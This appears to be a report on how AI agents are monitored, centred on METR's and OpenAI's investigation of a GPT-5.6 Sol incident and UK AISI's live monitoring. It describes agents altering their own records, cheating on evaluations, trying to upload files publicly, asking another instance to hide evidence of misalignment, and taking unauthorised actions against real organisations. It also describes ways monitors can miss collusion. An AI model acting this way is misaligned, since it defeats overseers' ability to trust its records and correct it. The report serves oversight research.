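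The altered records are a problem for any monitor that relies on transcripts. METR found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out having missed subtler changes. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors read. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but if METR is right about the transcripts it received, a monitor reading them would have seen some false results.

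GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR then asked a second analyst to review the behaviour. The second analyst moved the assessment further from the truth, replying that the first might have overstated the concern because the other agents had approved. METR saw no evidence that either analyst was lying. The case shows how a second opinion from the same model can add false confidence without any collusion.

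METR could not rule out collusion elsewhere. Its investigators write, "We were not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive." They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected any. They also worried that reading about so much cooperation among agents could make an AI analyst more likely to think of colluding itself.

The analysts can be trusted more when a person can check their results. METR asked the analysts to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had sent them. They found the exact action for 93 and probably identified the right agent for another six. An investigator can check such a match by opening the transcript. METR also compared 20 of its estimated times for agents' actions with exact times from OpenAI, and found the estimates accurate to within a few minutes.

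Claims that something did not happen are much harder to check. If an analyst reports that agents rarely tried to deceive people, an investigator would have to read the transcripts it passed over to check for omissions. METR's staff read some randomly chosen passages, but a small sample could easily miss a rare event. The finding that no agent alerted a person has the same weakness, although an analyst trying to protect the agents would have had little reason to hide such an alert.

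Even so, METR concluded that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had contained only a million tokens, one person would have needed more than thirty years to read them full time. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but the realistic alternative was for three people to read a tiny part of the evidence.

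The analysts were clearly better than no AI help, but the investigation cannot show whether they were better than a trusted model.

### How OpenAI monitors its agents

OpenAI uses some of its most capable models to monitor its internal agents. At one stage the main monitor for its coding agents was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which could read everything an agent had seen, written and done. OpenAI also ran other monitors, including older models, over the same transcripts. This setup resembles the mixed pair in the earlier calculation, in which a trusted monitor limits the damage if the stronger one colludes.

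The monitors caught agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought the agents were mostly too eager to complete their tasks, and had not yet detected any deliberate sabotage. These results show that a capable model will report at least some misconduct by closely related models, but not that it would report a serious plot, because the monitors had not found one.

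When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the Hugging Face findings came out, OpenAI shared incidents that its internal monitoring had found. They included attempts by the model to get another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. METR saw these discoveries as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could also catch more dangerous tendencies.

METR's own tests showed how much a capability estimate can depend on catching ordinary cheating. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. If monitors had missed much more of the cheating, METR could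 have greatly overestimated what the model could do without cheating.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also ran monitors over old training records and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original and copied it. Training rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. A monitor that finds such a case months later can help explain what went wrong, but a developer needs to know before the reward changes the model's behaviour.

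OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For models in its more capable Astra class, the requirement covers every use that involves tools. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor issues an alert. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

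This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which could have changed the outcome on June 27. But it is practical only if serious alerts are rare, since each false alarm may interrupt research. It also leaves time for an agent to act. OpenAI is working on systems that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answered.

A separate system, called auto-review, uses another model to check a coding agent's actions before they happen. When an action requires extra permission, the reviewer can block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. That might be enough to stop an attack if an early flag ends the run, but not if the agent can try again.

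### The AI Security Institute's live monitor

UK AISI began monitoring its evaluations in real time after an incident during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its agents had internet access and some took action against real people and organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and then found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. It traced 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

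The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by October it had restricted internet access, changed how it designed the tests and added live monitoring. It then resumed most of its evaluation work. Live monitoring gives staff a chance to intervene during a run, whereas an investigation after a suspicious data transfer can only establish what the agents have already done. Tighter internet controls also protect people if the monitor fails.

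An outside evaluator can more easily have one developer's model monitor another's, but using models from different developers is a limited safeguard. In the incident, models from two developers both took unauthorised actions in the same test.

### Published miss rates

Developers often measure miss rates on fabricated transcripts because real examples of misconduct are scarce. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how researchers produced the test cases.

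Where a monitor falls in that range greatly affects how a company should interpret its alerts. If a monitor has caught 100 real cases, it has probably missed none at a miss rate of 0.2%, but about 30 at a rate of 23%. The rate for real misconduct may also fall outside the range. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

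The small number of alerts from OpenAI's internal system could therefore reflect rare misconduct, a high miss rate or some of both.

### What experts expected

Two months before the Hugging Face incident, UK AISI published its study of AI oversight, based on existing research and interviews with 25 experts at AI developers, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations. AISI concluded that current methods largely work well for today's systems, but that the properties they depend on are likely to weaken and newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace them.

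It identified more than twenty ways this could happen. Overseers can currently examine a model's internal activity, written reasoning, actions and communication with other agents. Any of these could become less informative. For example, models might come to reason without writing their thoughts down.

The experts disagreed about how serious some of these risks are. They disputed whether models that reason entirely in their internal activity will replace those that reason in text, which would deprive monitors of one of their best sources of evidence. They also disputed whether watching and restricting models' actions would be enough to prevent harm if monitors couldn't read the models' reasoning. That may depend on the kind of misconduct, since monitors in METR's earlier tests needed the reasoning more to detect sandbagging than to detect reward hacking.

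The experts also disagreed about whether staged tests of misbehaviour provide meaningful evidence, and whether models trained to be honest and transparent would remain so outside the training environment. Both questions affect how much a developer can trust a monitor.

The July incident supports the view that written reasoning is still useful. The agents discussed cheating openly, and METR found no evidence that they tried to disguise their reasoning, even while they were trying to alter other parts of their records. This may be partly because OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning. But the incident also showed that written reasoning gives no protection when nobody is monitoring it.

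By December, UK AISI's pre-release tests indicated that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. UK AISI had warned in its May study that developers do not routinely track many of these properties, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

### What companies cannot count

A company's incident statistics omit any misbehavior that its monitors miss and nobody discovers another way. A fall in recorded incidents is therefore hard to interpret. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

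Two monitors can provide a rough estimate of how many harmful transcripts both missed, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose monitor A finds 40 harmful transcripts, monitor B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. B found half of A's cases. If it also found half of all harmful transcripts, there are 60 in total. The monitors found 50 different ones, which leaves about 10 that neither found.

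The method assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. If the same cases are easy for both, B will find a larger share of A's cases than of the rest, and the estimate will be too low. Suppose that another 40 transcripts contain misconduct that neither monitor can recognise, or that both conceal. Neither monitor's list would change, and the company would still estimate that only 10 cases had gone unreported. To find the other 40, it would need evidence that does not depend on either monitor, such as random human checks, security logs or complaints from people who were harmed. Evidence of this kind led to the discovery in both July incidents.

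Companies also influence what outsiders learn about detected failures. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. The two organisations agreed on the questions, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that it knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions.

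The choice of transcripts also affected what the investigators found. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. METR suspected that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own check put the share at about 30%. The company then invited the investigators back and provided a set that covered a little over 90%. They learned that agents had successfully altered some of their records only after they had this larger set.
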